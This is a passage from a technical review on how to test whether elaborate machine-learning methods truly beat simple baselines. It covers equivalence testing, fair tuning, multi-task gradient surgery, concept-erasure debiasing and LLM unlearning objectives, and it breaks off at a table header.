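Kurin and colleagues prove in general that PCGrad's update is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights recomputed at every step. Xin and colleagues tracked these weights during training and found that they hardly changed in most runs, so a fixed pair could replace them. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) gives another reason for a tie, which is that gradient surgery and a plain mixture produce almost identical updates once the two gradients are nearly at right angles.

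### Are the scores really equal?

Many claimed ties are differences that were not statistically significant. Suppose each method gets six training runs with different seeds, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $8\sqrt{2/6} \approx 4.6$ points. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.23 standard errors, or about 10 points, on either side of the observed difference.

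If the elaborate method averages 7 points higher, the interval runs from about −3 to 17. A researcher could truthfully report no significant difference, yet the data are compatible with a 17-point advantage. (Six runs is also more than many papers have.)

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the methods differ by at least a margin $\delta$. The researcher fixes this equivalence margin in advance, and any smaller difference counts as no difference. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $+\delta$ or more and one against $-\delta$ or less, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

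With six seeds per method and a standard deviation of 8 points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between two methods extends about 8.4 points either side. Two methods with identical averages would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Each method would need about 45 runs to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the methods truly are equal.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a real case in which two ways of training an image model came within 0.006 of each other on AUROC. AUROC is a detection score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the test did not certify equivalence. In simulations, it had about a 3% chance of doing so. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were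 exactly equal.

The number of test questions matters too, and fewer are needed when both models answer the same ones. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied models that developers had shrunk to save memory. At the typical rate of disagreement between a shrunken model and its original, Singh's formula requires 1,855 shared questions to certify that the two score within 2 points of each other, against 7,722 if their answers are treated as independent samples. The formula's stated 80% chance of success is too high. Certification requires passing two one-sided tests, and the formula gives each an 80% chance. Because the two can't both fail at once, both succeed only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of certifying takes about 2,570 shared questions.

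To argue against the elaborate method, a researcher needs only one of the two tests, the non-inferiority test. It has to rule out only that the simple method is worse by more than the margin, because a better simple method would also support the argument. In the six-seed example, the elaborate method's true advantage could still be up to 8.4 points larger than the observed one under this test.

The choice of margin can change whether two methods count as equivalent, so researchers have to fix it before they see the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs for routing text among a model's sub-networks. Five of ten pairs of designs passed as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten passed with 0.03. Researchers also need to justify the margin, because a difference of a given size might matter a great deal on one scale and not at all on another. *Architecture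 Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares linear probes with small neural networks, sets its margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance based on how flat the scores were across the best three layers. For an elaborate training method, a sensible margin is the smallest gain that would make the method worth using. Singh audited 16 equivalence claims about shrunken models and found that none stated a margin in advance.

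By this standard, the evidence from multi-task learning is weaker than its reputation suggests. Kurin and colleagues inferred ties from overlapping 95% intervals, on one dataset with three runs per method. Such intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. Their results support their claim that no specialised optimizer wins consistently, but don't show that the methods perform equally well. Xin and colleagues have better evidence because they compared whole trade-off curves, although they too judged the match from plots.

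### Did both methods get the same chances?

An under-tuned baseline can make almost any new method look good. Researchers often try just three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting points and took the best result from each. The spread among these nine results was six to seven times the spread from changing the seed at a fixed learning rate. Rerunning both methods with more seeds would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of learning rates.

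Published scores for the same method differ accordingly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, four papers by other groups report errors from 8.71% to 9.99% for an ordinary sum of losses. After an extensive search, Xin and colleagues got 9.23% for a weighted sum and 9.35% for PCGrad.

The comparison can also give the simple method an advantage. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) searched for good fixed weights on three datasets of street and indoor scenes. The table shows each method's average performance loss, in per cent, relative to a separate network for each task. A negative number means the shared network did better.

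| Dataset | Equal weights | PCGrad | Best specialised optimizer | Best weights from 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityScapes | 10.62 | 10.07 | −0.92 (FAMO) | −1.42 |
| NYUv2 | 0.97 | −1.04 | −6.35 (FairGrad) | −6.73 |
| NuScenes | 1.14 | 4.41 | 0.63 (IMTL-G) | −0.44 |

Weights found by search come first every time, and PCGrad is well behind. But the search used twenty runs, which on CityScapes took as much compute as about nine runs of PCGrad. FAMO came within half a point of the searched weights on CityScapes without any search. On NuScenes a single run takes 156 hours, so twenty would take more than four months on the same hardware. The best of twenty also benefits from luck. If all twenty settings were equally good, the top score would still be nearly two standard deviations above the average. Retraining the best setting with new seeds would remove that advantage.

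Equal tuning can mean an equal number of runs or equal compute, and the choice matters when one method is much slower. In experiments on CelebA by Kurin and colleagues, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data as the plain sum. Given equal compute, the plain sum could therefore have about 35 runs for each PCGrad run, or it could use a bigger network. Xin and colleagues found that a translation model four times as deep trained about as fast with the plain sum as the original did with separate gradients for each language, and the deeper model improved the whole trade-off curve. Organisers of a 2023 unlearning contest instead limited every entry to roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

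Giving both methods the same tuning tool doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of making Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget invented authors from TOFU. Gradient difference subtracts the forget gradient from the retain gradient with fixed weights. The paper's own method, NGDiff, first scales both gradients to the same length. In the main results, NGDiff kept a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for gradient difference with equal weights, but only NGDiff had an automatic learning-rate tuner. With hand-tuned rates for both, NGDiff scored 0.61 and gradient difference 0.31, so about a third of the gap came from the tuner. But when gradient difference was given the tuner as well, its utility fell to 0.03.

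The methods in the same experiments also differed in their training data. Bu and colleagues ran a version of negative preference optimization that trained only on the forget set, while NGDiff also trained on the retain set. Phi-1.5 had a utility of zero after negative preference optimization. Some of the gap in utility between the two methods may be due to the retain data rather than their formulas.

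Projection often uses privileged information too. Mean Projection and LEACE require labels showing which biographies are about women, and a direction for reward hacking may come from examples that somebody has labelled as hacks. If a projection with such labels ties with an elaborate method that has none, the elaborate method may be valuable because it works without labels. The researcher can give both methods the labels, or report the comparison as one between different kinds of supervision. If instead the elaborate method had more data and more tuning and still only tied, the case against it is stronger.

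Finally, each method's setting on its trade-off curve has to be chosen fairly. On the translation task, Xin and colleagues found that an optimizer called MGDA beat PCGrad if French counted for 90% of the score, while PCGrad won if both languages counted equally. The two methods had reached different points on the same curve. Bu and colleagues ran gradient difference at several weights for this reason. With a weight of 0.9 on the retain set, the model kept nearly all its utility but still reproduced most of the forbidden text. At 0.7, it forgot the text but kept less utility than with NGDiff. Testing several weights makes a gain from NGDiff more credible than a comparison at one weight would.

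### Does the score measure the goal?

Two methods can tie because the test is too easy. On Phi-1.5, equal-weight gradient difference and NGDiff nearly tied, at 0.027 and 0.024, on how much of the forgotten text the model could still reproduce. Anyone who measured only that would have missed the large difference in utility that Bu and colleagues found.

By the theorem in *LEACE*, all concept erasure methods that equalise the class averages must tie if the test is a linear classifier's convex loss on the data used to fit the methods. Such a tie doesn't show which method leaves less of the concept for a nonlinear classifier to find, or which preserves more of the other information.

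Averages hide differences as well. Singh found 145 cases in which a shrunken model and its original had exactly the same accuracy on a benchmark, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Triantafillou and colleagues found the same problem in unlearning, where they measured how easily an attacker could tell a model that had undergone unlearning from one retrained without the forgotten data. Two methods could get similar overall scores and still behave very differently on many of the forgotten examples, so the contest scored each example separately before combining the scores. A good average doesn't show that a model has forgotten the photograph a particular person asked a company to delete.

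The scoring rule can affect results more than the method does. In one of Singh's checks, changing the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised measured accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the text was identical. If unlearning changes how a model phrases its answers, a rule like this could create or hide a gap between methods.

A defender of the elaborate method can always ask for one more test, so it is reasonable to limit this objection to the paper's original claim. If a paper claims its method reduces memorisation at equal utility, and projection matches it on both, then the method has shown no advantage over projection on those measures. Defenders who believe the benefit lies elsewhere, such as in making it harder to teach the model the material again, can name a test for it and run it on both methods.

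### What counts as simple

Projection is the simple method in some comparisons and the elaborate one in others, which shows that simplicity depends on what one counts. PCGrad takes little code and adds no settings to tune, but it needs a separate gradient for each task at every step. The weighted sum needs only one gradient, but someone has to find the weights. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) point out in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

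Unlearning usually has two losses, one for the forget set and one for the retain set, so a weighted sum of them has only one number to tune. That makes it simpler than projection by almost any measure. An elaborate unlearning method that beats projection may still need to be compared with a tuned weighted sum, and projection methods should be too. For erasure, LEACE has a closed formula with nothing to tune, while R-LACE trains a classifier and a projection against each other. Calling a method "simple" is most useful when the paper also reports how many settings were tuned, how many gradients are computed per step, how many extra networks are trained and which labels are required.

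### What a tie leaves open

An elaborate method that ties with a simple baseline at one model size may still beat it at a larger one. Royer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on pairs of image collections. With photographs and sketches, joint training did worse than separate training in some of the smaller networks and better in larger ones. They didn't compare projection with a rival method, but that ranking may well depend on size too. Xin and colleagues chose small translation models so that the tasks would compete, which should have favoured the specialised optimizers. That is a good reason to doubt that those optimizers would do better in larger models, though this would still need to be tested.

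In theory, a network's size could affect whether methods tie. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analysed linear networks with one shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any set of positive weights achieves this, so every sensible method ties. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and weighted sums can't reach some of the best compromises. Hu and colleagues tested this by fitting a network with a single hidden unit to three robot-arm tasks, using 100,000 random sets of weights. Most of the solutions favoured one or two tasks. MGDA found a balanced solution that none of the weighted sums had reached.

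This rules out the general claim that a weighted sum can always match a specialised optimizer, but Hu and colleagues say it doesn't refute Xin and colleagues, whose experiments used much larger, nonlinear networks.

Later work on language models also suggests that whether an elaborate method beats a simple baseline depends on the setting. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) introduces a controller for training on several goals at once, which performs on par with a weighted sum when the goals already improve together and helps when they interfere. A study limited to compatible goals would have found the controller unnecessary. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that applying gradient surgery separately to parts of the network beat other multi-task baselines, including model merging, in chat and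 instruction following.

A tie can also mean that both methods failed. On CityScapes, PCGrad and equal weights scored about half a point apart, and both were about 10% worse than separate networks. Including the untreated model exposes this kind of tie. It also helps to include a method that ought to perform differently. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a different type of router, and the 90% interval for that router's difference excludes zero, so the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a real difference.

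A tie also doesn't show whether two methods work in the same way or whether they would still perform equally well after longer training. Finding out whether they work in the same way requires controls that remove one component at a time.

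## Debiasing: one projection against iterative and adversarial methods

Research on debiasing offers some of the most direct comparisons between a single projection and more elaborate methods. Most of these comparisons use representations from GloVe or BERT. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a whole biography into a list of 768 numbers.

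### From hand-picked word pairs to a formula

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed using a projection to remove gender from word vectors. They took pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and looked for the main directions of the differences. Removing those directions was supposed to make words like "nurse" neutral.

Gonen and Goldberg objected in 2019 that the bias was still recoverable. As Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the test, they took a word's 100 nearest neighbours after debiasing and checked whether those neighbours had leaned male or female before. If "nurse" still sits among words that used to lean female, anyone can infer that "nurse" did too. Ravfogel and colleagues later found a more basic failure. After they removed between one and ten of Bolukbasi's directions, a linear classifier could still tell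 male-leaning words from female-leaning ones about as well as before.

Later methods used labelled examples, rather than a few word pairs, to learn what to remove. INLP, from *Null It Out*, did this with a series of linear classifiers. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict gender from the model's representations, and updates the whole model to make its predictions worse. R-LACE keeps the adversary but learns only a projection instead of changing the whole model. Mean Projection and then LEACE calculated the projection with a formula instead of searching for it.

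### One projection or fourteen

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared Mean Projection with INLP on GloVe word embeddings. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 closest to "he" minus "she" and the 7,500 closest to "she" minus "he". Before projection, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After one mean projection, its accuracy was 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The test suits a single projection, though, because a single direction defined the two groups.

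INLP also did more damage to unrelated words than Mean Projection. Mean Projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. The methods performed similarly on Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test, where the score for stereotyped professions fell from 85.2% to 74.5% with Mean Projection and to 73.4% with INLP. Plenty of bias remained with both methods.

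INLP did better on two other measures. The first was the correlation between word-vector similarity and human similarity ratings, which rose from 0.373 to 0.489 with INLP but only to 0.385 with Mean Projection. The second was a set of three tests of how closely male and female names sit to stereotyped words, where zero means no bias. INLP scored 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310, and Mean Projection scored 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110. INLP's extra rounds may remove subtler traces of gender that a single projection misses.

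To check this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.478, nearly as high as with INLP. This combination did about as well as INLP on the first name test, slightly worse on the second and better on the third, where INLP had overshot into the opposite bias. Random projections without the initial mean projection slightly worsened most of the name scores. Removing gender once therefore mattered, but INLP's later rounds seem to have helped mainly by reducing the number of dimensions. A developer might still want that improvement, but it isn't evidence that those rounds removed more gender information.

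### Predicting occupations from biographies

Biographies are a harder test because the gender labels don't come from a direction in the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's representations of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, compressed them to 300 numbers each, and trained a linear classifier to predict occupation. The gap in the table is the typical difference, across 28 occupations, between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier predicts correctly, so 0.145 means 14.5 percentage points. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time.

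| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one well-chosen direction hid gender from a linear classifier and lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 points. INLP removed 100 directions to hide it and lowered occupation accuracy by 7.2 points. INLP left a slightly smaller gender gap than removing the single direction did, but so did R-LACE when it removed 100 directions, even though its first direction had already reduced gender accuracy to chance.

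Adversarial training of the whole model did much worse. During training, the opposing network's accuracy fell almost to chance, as intended. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, so the training had worked only against the particular network it used. The model's gap was 0.124 with a linear opposing network and 0.128 with a nonlinear one, no better than the 0.123 of an ordinary fine-tuned model. R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers in the fine-tuned model too, but its gap of 0.117 differed from the ordinary model's by no more than the variation between runs.

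R-LACE finds its one direction through an adversarial search, so its success doesn't show that a simple formula would do as well. *LEACE* makes that comparison on the same kind of representations. The LEACE method reduced linear gender prediction to chance with a small edit, while R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. Neither paper includes Mean Projection in its biography experiments.

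### Why the gap can come back

With LEACE, occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. This undid most of the improvement in fairness, even though a linear classifier still couldn't predict gender.

This is possible because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, while the gap is measured between women and men *in the same occupation*. Suppose a dataset of nurses and surgeons has equally many women and men, and 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. Each representation has one number for occupation (+1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and one for gender. The occupation number averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. LEACE removes the gender number and also shifts the occupation number by 0.6,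 down for women and up for men, so both averages become zero. A female nurse now has an occupation number of 0.4 and a male nurse 1.6, although both had 1 before the erasure.

In this example the shift works against the stereotype, so it could cancel part of an existing bias or overcorrect it. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise conclude that the link between predicting gender and the gap is not clear-cut.

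Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried to reduce the gap more directly in their biography experiment. They computed a separate mean projection for each of the 28 occupations, using the average representations of women's and men's biographies in that occupation. On BERT's representations, they compared these projections with 300 rounds of INLP. Occupation accuracy was 75.2% with Mean Projection and 74.7% with INLP, but INLP had the smaller gap, 0.065 against 0.083. With averaged word vectors, Mean Projection had both higher accuracy (75.6% against 73.6%) and a smaller gap (0.092 against 0.103).

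For a third representation, which records only which words occur, the reported gap is 0.001 for Mean Projection and 0.111 for INLP. The 0.001 is hard to believe. With about 14,000 biographies per occupation, even a perfectly fair classifier tested on all of them would typically show a gap of about 0.007 by chance. Without the 0.001 result, Mean Projection, which uses 28 projections, and INLP, which uses hundreds, are roughly tied on the biographies.

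### When the plainest projection loses

*LEACE* also tested erasure inside language models by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer, the fewest possible for 18 classes. INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class.

The more revealing comparison was with SAL, another closed-form method. SAL projects orthogonally along the directions that covary with the concept, so it is close to Mean Projection for many classes. SAL and LEACE both hide the concept from linear classifiers. The researchers applied each method at every layer of several language models and measured the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, the loss was 0.69 both without any edit and after erasing random directions. It rose to 1.73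 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. A predictor based only on token frequencies scores 2.90, so the model did worse than this baseline after SAL.

Some of the damage was unavoidable, because language modeling depends on information about parts of speech. But LEACE, which adjusts for correlations between the numbers in a representation, gave the same guarantee with far less damage. The difference is likely to matter most when a developer erases a concept with many classes or edits many layers.

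### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

All the methods so far aim to stop linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after they applied R-LACE to GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier could only guess gender, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it with over 90% accuracy.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to make the whole distribution of representations the same for women and men, not only the average. Their method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to learn an orthogonal projection that reduces the difference between the two distributions, measured by a statistic that is zero only when they are identical. This projection may remove hundreds of dimensions. The best version of LEOPARD runs LEACE first.

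The next table gives their results on biographies. One small neural network predicts gender and another predicts occupation. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasure methods, each of which passes representations through its own neural network.

| Method | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 400 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
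| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |

LEACE barely changed the nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender. LEOPARD brought that accuracy within about six points of chance but lowered occupation accuracy by ten points. Bringing gender accuracy all the way to chance lowered occupation accuracy by 26 points. FaRM lowered occupation accuracy by 24 points and KRaM by 29, and neither brought gender accuracy as close to chance as LEOPARD did.

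The simple method, LEACE, still improved LEOPARD's results considerably. Without LEACE as a first step, LEOPARD had to cut the representation to ten dimensions to bring gender accuracy down to 58.8%, and occupation accuracy fell to 53.4%. Running LEACE first gave almost the same gender accuracy and kept occupation accuracy at 70.1%. Gradient descent apparently has difficulty removing a strong linear signal that LEACE's formula removes in one step.

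Part of the loss in occupation-prediction accuracy comes from the data, not the methods. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so a person's occupation is a clue to their gender. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) calculate that someone who knew only the occupation could guess gender correctly 62% of the time. If gender can be guessed from a representation less often than that, then the representation can't contain enough information to identify everyone's occupation.

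Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment on tweets avoids this conflict because its dataset is balanced, so dialect gives no clue to sentiment. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad after erasing whether they were written in African-American or Standard American English. LEACE reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting dialect only from 88.0% to 84.5%. FaRM and KRaM both reduced it to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. They also improved fairness more. A measure of how differently the sentiment classifier labels the two groups' tweets fell from 0.26 to 0.17 with LEACE, 0.06 with FaRM and 0.04 with KRaM. This is the best result for the elaborate methods in any of these comparisons. LEOPARD did less well, with 57.2% on dialect and 70.2% on sentiment when it kept 15 dimensions.

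On biographies, it is less clear that nonlinear erasure makes decisions fairer than a single projection does. With LEOPARD at 250 dimensions, the gap for a nonlinear occupation classifier fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and accuracy dropped by nine points. Removing R-LACE's single direction cut the gap for a linear classifier from 0.145 to 0.109 with almost no loss of accuracy. The two classifiers are different, so these figures don't show which method is better. A row for LEACE would have answered the question, but Saillenfest and Lemberger's table of fairness results for biographies doesn't include one.

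### Removing selected components

TaCo is more targeted. Jourdan and colleagues start with models already fine-tuned to predict occupations, such as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They compress the final representation to 20 components and estimate how much each matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation. Then they delete the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and retrain the occupation classifier on the rest. In RoBERTa, one component had an importance of 32% for gender and only 5% for occupation, and the words that contributed to it included "she" and "his". Another had an importance of 12% for gender and 33% for occupation, and mostly reflected whether the person was a professor.

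The TaCo paper deleted between 1 and 19 components in four models, with five runs each, and compared the results with INLP, R-LACE and LEACE. LEACE and R-LACE were best at hiding gender from linear classifiers. Against a nonlinear classifier, TaCo had the better trade-off, greatly reducing accuracy on gender with little loss on occupations. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the advantage is hard to measure exactly.

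LEACE destroys the information along the direction it removes, but a nonlinear classifier can still find gender in the dimensions that remain. The same can happen with the components TaCo keeps, and the TaCo paper acknowledges that a component may mix gender with occupation. This weakens the paper's argument that no classifier can recover gender after TaCo because the method destroys information instead of hiding it.

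It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right components. Compressing 768 numbers to 20 discards a lot of information before TaCo deletes anything, and in a model fine-tuned on occupations, a few strong components probably hold most of the information needed for that task. The experiments don't include a run that keeps all 20 components or one that deletes components at random. Those would be the first controls to try, given that random projections on GloVe did nearly as well as INLP.

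### A simple method that isn't a projection

Fairness research on tables of data, such as census records, offers a similar comparison with a different simple method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested post-processing, which leaves a trained model's scores alone and changes only the cutoff for a positive decision. Each racial group gets its own cutoff, chosen so that error rates are similar across groups. This is not a projection, and it erases nothing from a representation. (Hardt was one of the people who proposed the method in 2016.)

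Cruz and Hardt tested four types of model, each on its own and with every compatible method from a set of five fairness methods, for 20 combinations in all. They trained each combination 50 times with different random settings in each of 11 scenarios drawn from six datasets, producing 11,000 models. In every scenario, they adjusted the cutoffs of the model with the most accurate scores. The resulting trade-off curve between accuracy and equal error rates matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals were wide on the smallest dataset, so the match there is weak evidence.

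Cruz and Hardt blame two errors for earlier results that favoured the elaborate methods. Researchers had required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly but let the other methods equalise them approximately, which makes higher accuracy easier to reach. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better because its underlying model was better. To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt reset each fairness-trained model's cutoffs for accuracy alone, which shows how good its scores are. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Those methods had apparently improved the predictions themselves, perhaps because some of them used much more computing time.

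The result may not carry over to biographies. According to theory, post-processing is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible. That is plausible for census tables, but the study didn't test text or images. Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group when making a decision, and an employer may not know an applicant's race or gender, or may not be allowed to use it.

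### When one projection is enough

A single projection is enough to hide a two-class attribute when the representations are fixed and only a linear classifier will use them, as when a logistic regression sorts biographies by occupation using representations from a frozen BERT. The theorem in *LEACE* guarantees this for the data used to compute the projection, and the experiments show that the projection reduces accuracy very little. LEACE is usually a better default than Mean Projection because it changes the representations less.

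One projection leaves the attribute almost fully readable to a neural network that uses the representations. Removing it more thoroughly lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on whether the attribute and the task are correlated. Nonlinear erasure lowered accuracy by two points on the balanced tweets and by ten or more on biographies. There may be no general way to avoid such losses. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept from every possible nonlinear classifier without other damage is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, since a representation could in principle contain the attribute in encrypted form.

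Hiding gender from a classifier doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. The experiments on gender, including the 2025 work on LEOPARD, used older representations from GloVe, BERT and similar encoders. Gao and colleagues asked language models to choose candidates for interviews, and these models pass each name through many nonlinear layers before they answer. A linear classifier's failure to find gender at one of those layers would be weak evidence of which candidates the model chooses, so a developer who edits such a model needs to measure its choices directly.

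## Unlearning: projection against newer objectives

Developers mostly choose between a projection and a more elaborate method in debiasing, but they can easily combine the two in unlearning, because the projection edits the gradient that the objective produces. Several papers therefore add a projection to each of several objectives, and their results help separate the objective's contribution from the projection's.

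### From gradient ascent to RMU

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget texts less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, write the loss to minimise as

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \log p_\theta(s),$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ forget texts and $p_\theta(s)$ is the probability the model gives to text $s$. This loss has no minimum, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The push doesn't weaken as the model forgets, either. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the token's own raw score is $1 - p$, which is largest when the model has already stopped producing the token. The same weights produce all other text, so the damage spreads. When Wang and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the TOFU authors, its utility fell from 0.63 to 0. (Utility combines scores on the other invented authors, real authors and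 facts about the world.)

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set. Its loss is $L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda R$, where $R$ is the usual loss on retain texts and $\lambda$ is typically 1. In the same test, the model kept a utility of 0.55. But $R$ can't fall below zero, while $L_{\text{GA}}$ has no lower bound, so the forgetting term can still dominate. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, utility dropped to 0.39.

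Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forgetting term so that it fades out:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left[1 + q(s)^{\beta}\right], \qquad q(s) = \frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating gives the gradient from gradient ascent, with each text multiplied by a weight of $2q^\beta/(1+q^\beta)$. At the start $q = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.67 when a text has become a thousand times less likely, and it falls to 0.02 when the text has become $10^{20}$ times less likely. For a 50-token answer, a factor of $10^{20}$ means each token has become about 2.5 times less likely on average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

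NPO kept utility at 0.49 in the 5% test without any retain data. Developers often add the retain loss to NPO too. SimNPO is a later, simpler version of NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores output probabilities. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. A developer picks a layer and a random direction $u$ of length one, then trains the model on

$$\text{mean}_{\text{forget}}\,|h_\theta(x) - c\,u|^2 \;+\; \alpha\;\text{mean}_{\text{retain}}\,|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)|^2,$$

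where $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activation for input $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation and $c$ sets how far to push. Hazardous text ends up with roughly the same meaningless activation whatever it is about, and later layers have little to work with. The forgetting term has a fixed target and reaches zero there, so it can't run away as gradient ascent does. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects ordinary text.

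### What the projection methods change

GRU, or gradient rectified unlearning, projects only on conflict, as PCGrad does, but protects only the retain side. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the retain gradient $r_t$, so GRU keeps a running average:

$$\bar r_t = (1-\gamma)\,\bar r_{t-1} + \gamma\, r_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, the average covers roughly the last twenty batches. This reduces noise but includes gradients computed before the latest updates. GRU also shortens any update longer than a threshold $\tau$. Wang and colleagues searched twelve values of $\gamma$ and seven of $\tau$ on validation data but describe no comparable search for the objectives without GRU.

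Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), which Zhou and colleagues built on Adam's geometry, projects only the gradients of the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output head. Its guarantee for the retain loss therefore doesn't cover any other weights that change. The restriction keeps the overhead low, and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model GU added between 1.3 and 3% to the running time.

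OrthoGrad projects against each retain example, trains on the retain set, and uses low-rank adapters. Shamsian and colleagues measured what these parts contribute by making Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recogniser, forget one speaker's voice. They repeated the experiment for five speakers. The original model got 11.1% of words wrong on the test set, and they aimed to keep the error rate close to that after unlearning.

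| Version | Words wrong on the test set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Project against the average retain gradient | 29.4% | 14.1 |
| Project against each example | 26.9% | 0.6 |
| Average gradient, with adapters | 41.2% | 25.7 |
| Each example, with adapters | 16.4% | 0.3 |
| Each example, with adapters and retain training | 14.0% | 0.6 |

Switching from the average gradient to single examples lowered the error by only 2.5 points, although it made the result far more stable. Adapters then lowered the error by another 10.5 points. That gain depended on combining them with single examples, because adapters raised the error when used with the average gradient.

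### How much comes from the objective and how much from projection?

Wang and colleagues ran seven objectives on TOFU with and without GRU, which fills all four cells of a two-by-two comparison of objective and projection. GRU uses retain data, but gradient ascent and NPO do not, so a comparison built on those two objectives would credit projection with the effect of the data. In the 5% test on Llama-2-7B, adding GRU to gradient ascent raised utility from 0 to 0.52, while GradDiff reached 0.55 with retain data and no projection.

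The table below therefore treats GradDiff as the simple objective and NPO, with the same retain loss added, as the elaborate one. All four columns use retain data. Each cell gives forget quality, then utility. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the model's answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, so the best possible score is 0.

| Model and share to forget | GradDiff | GradDiff + GRU | NPO | NPO + GRU |
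|---|---|---|---|---|
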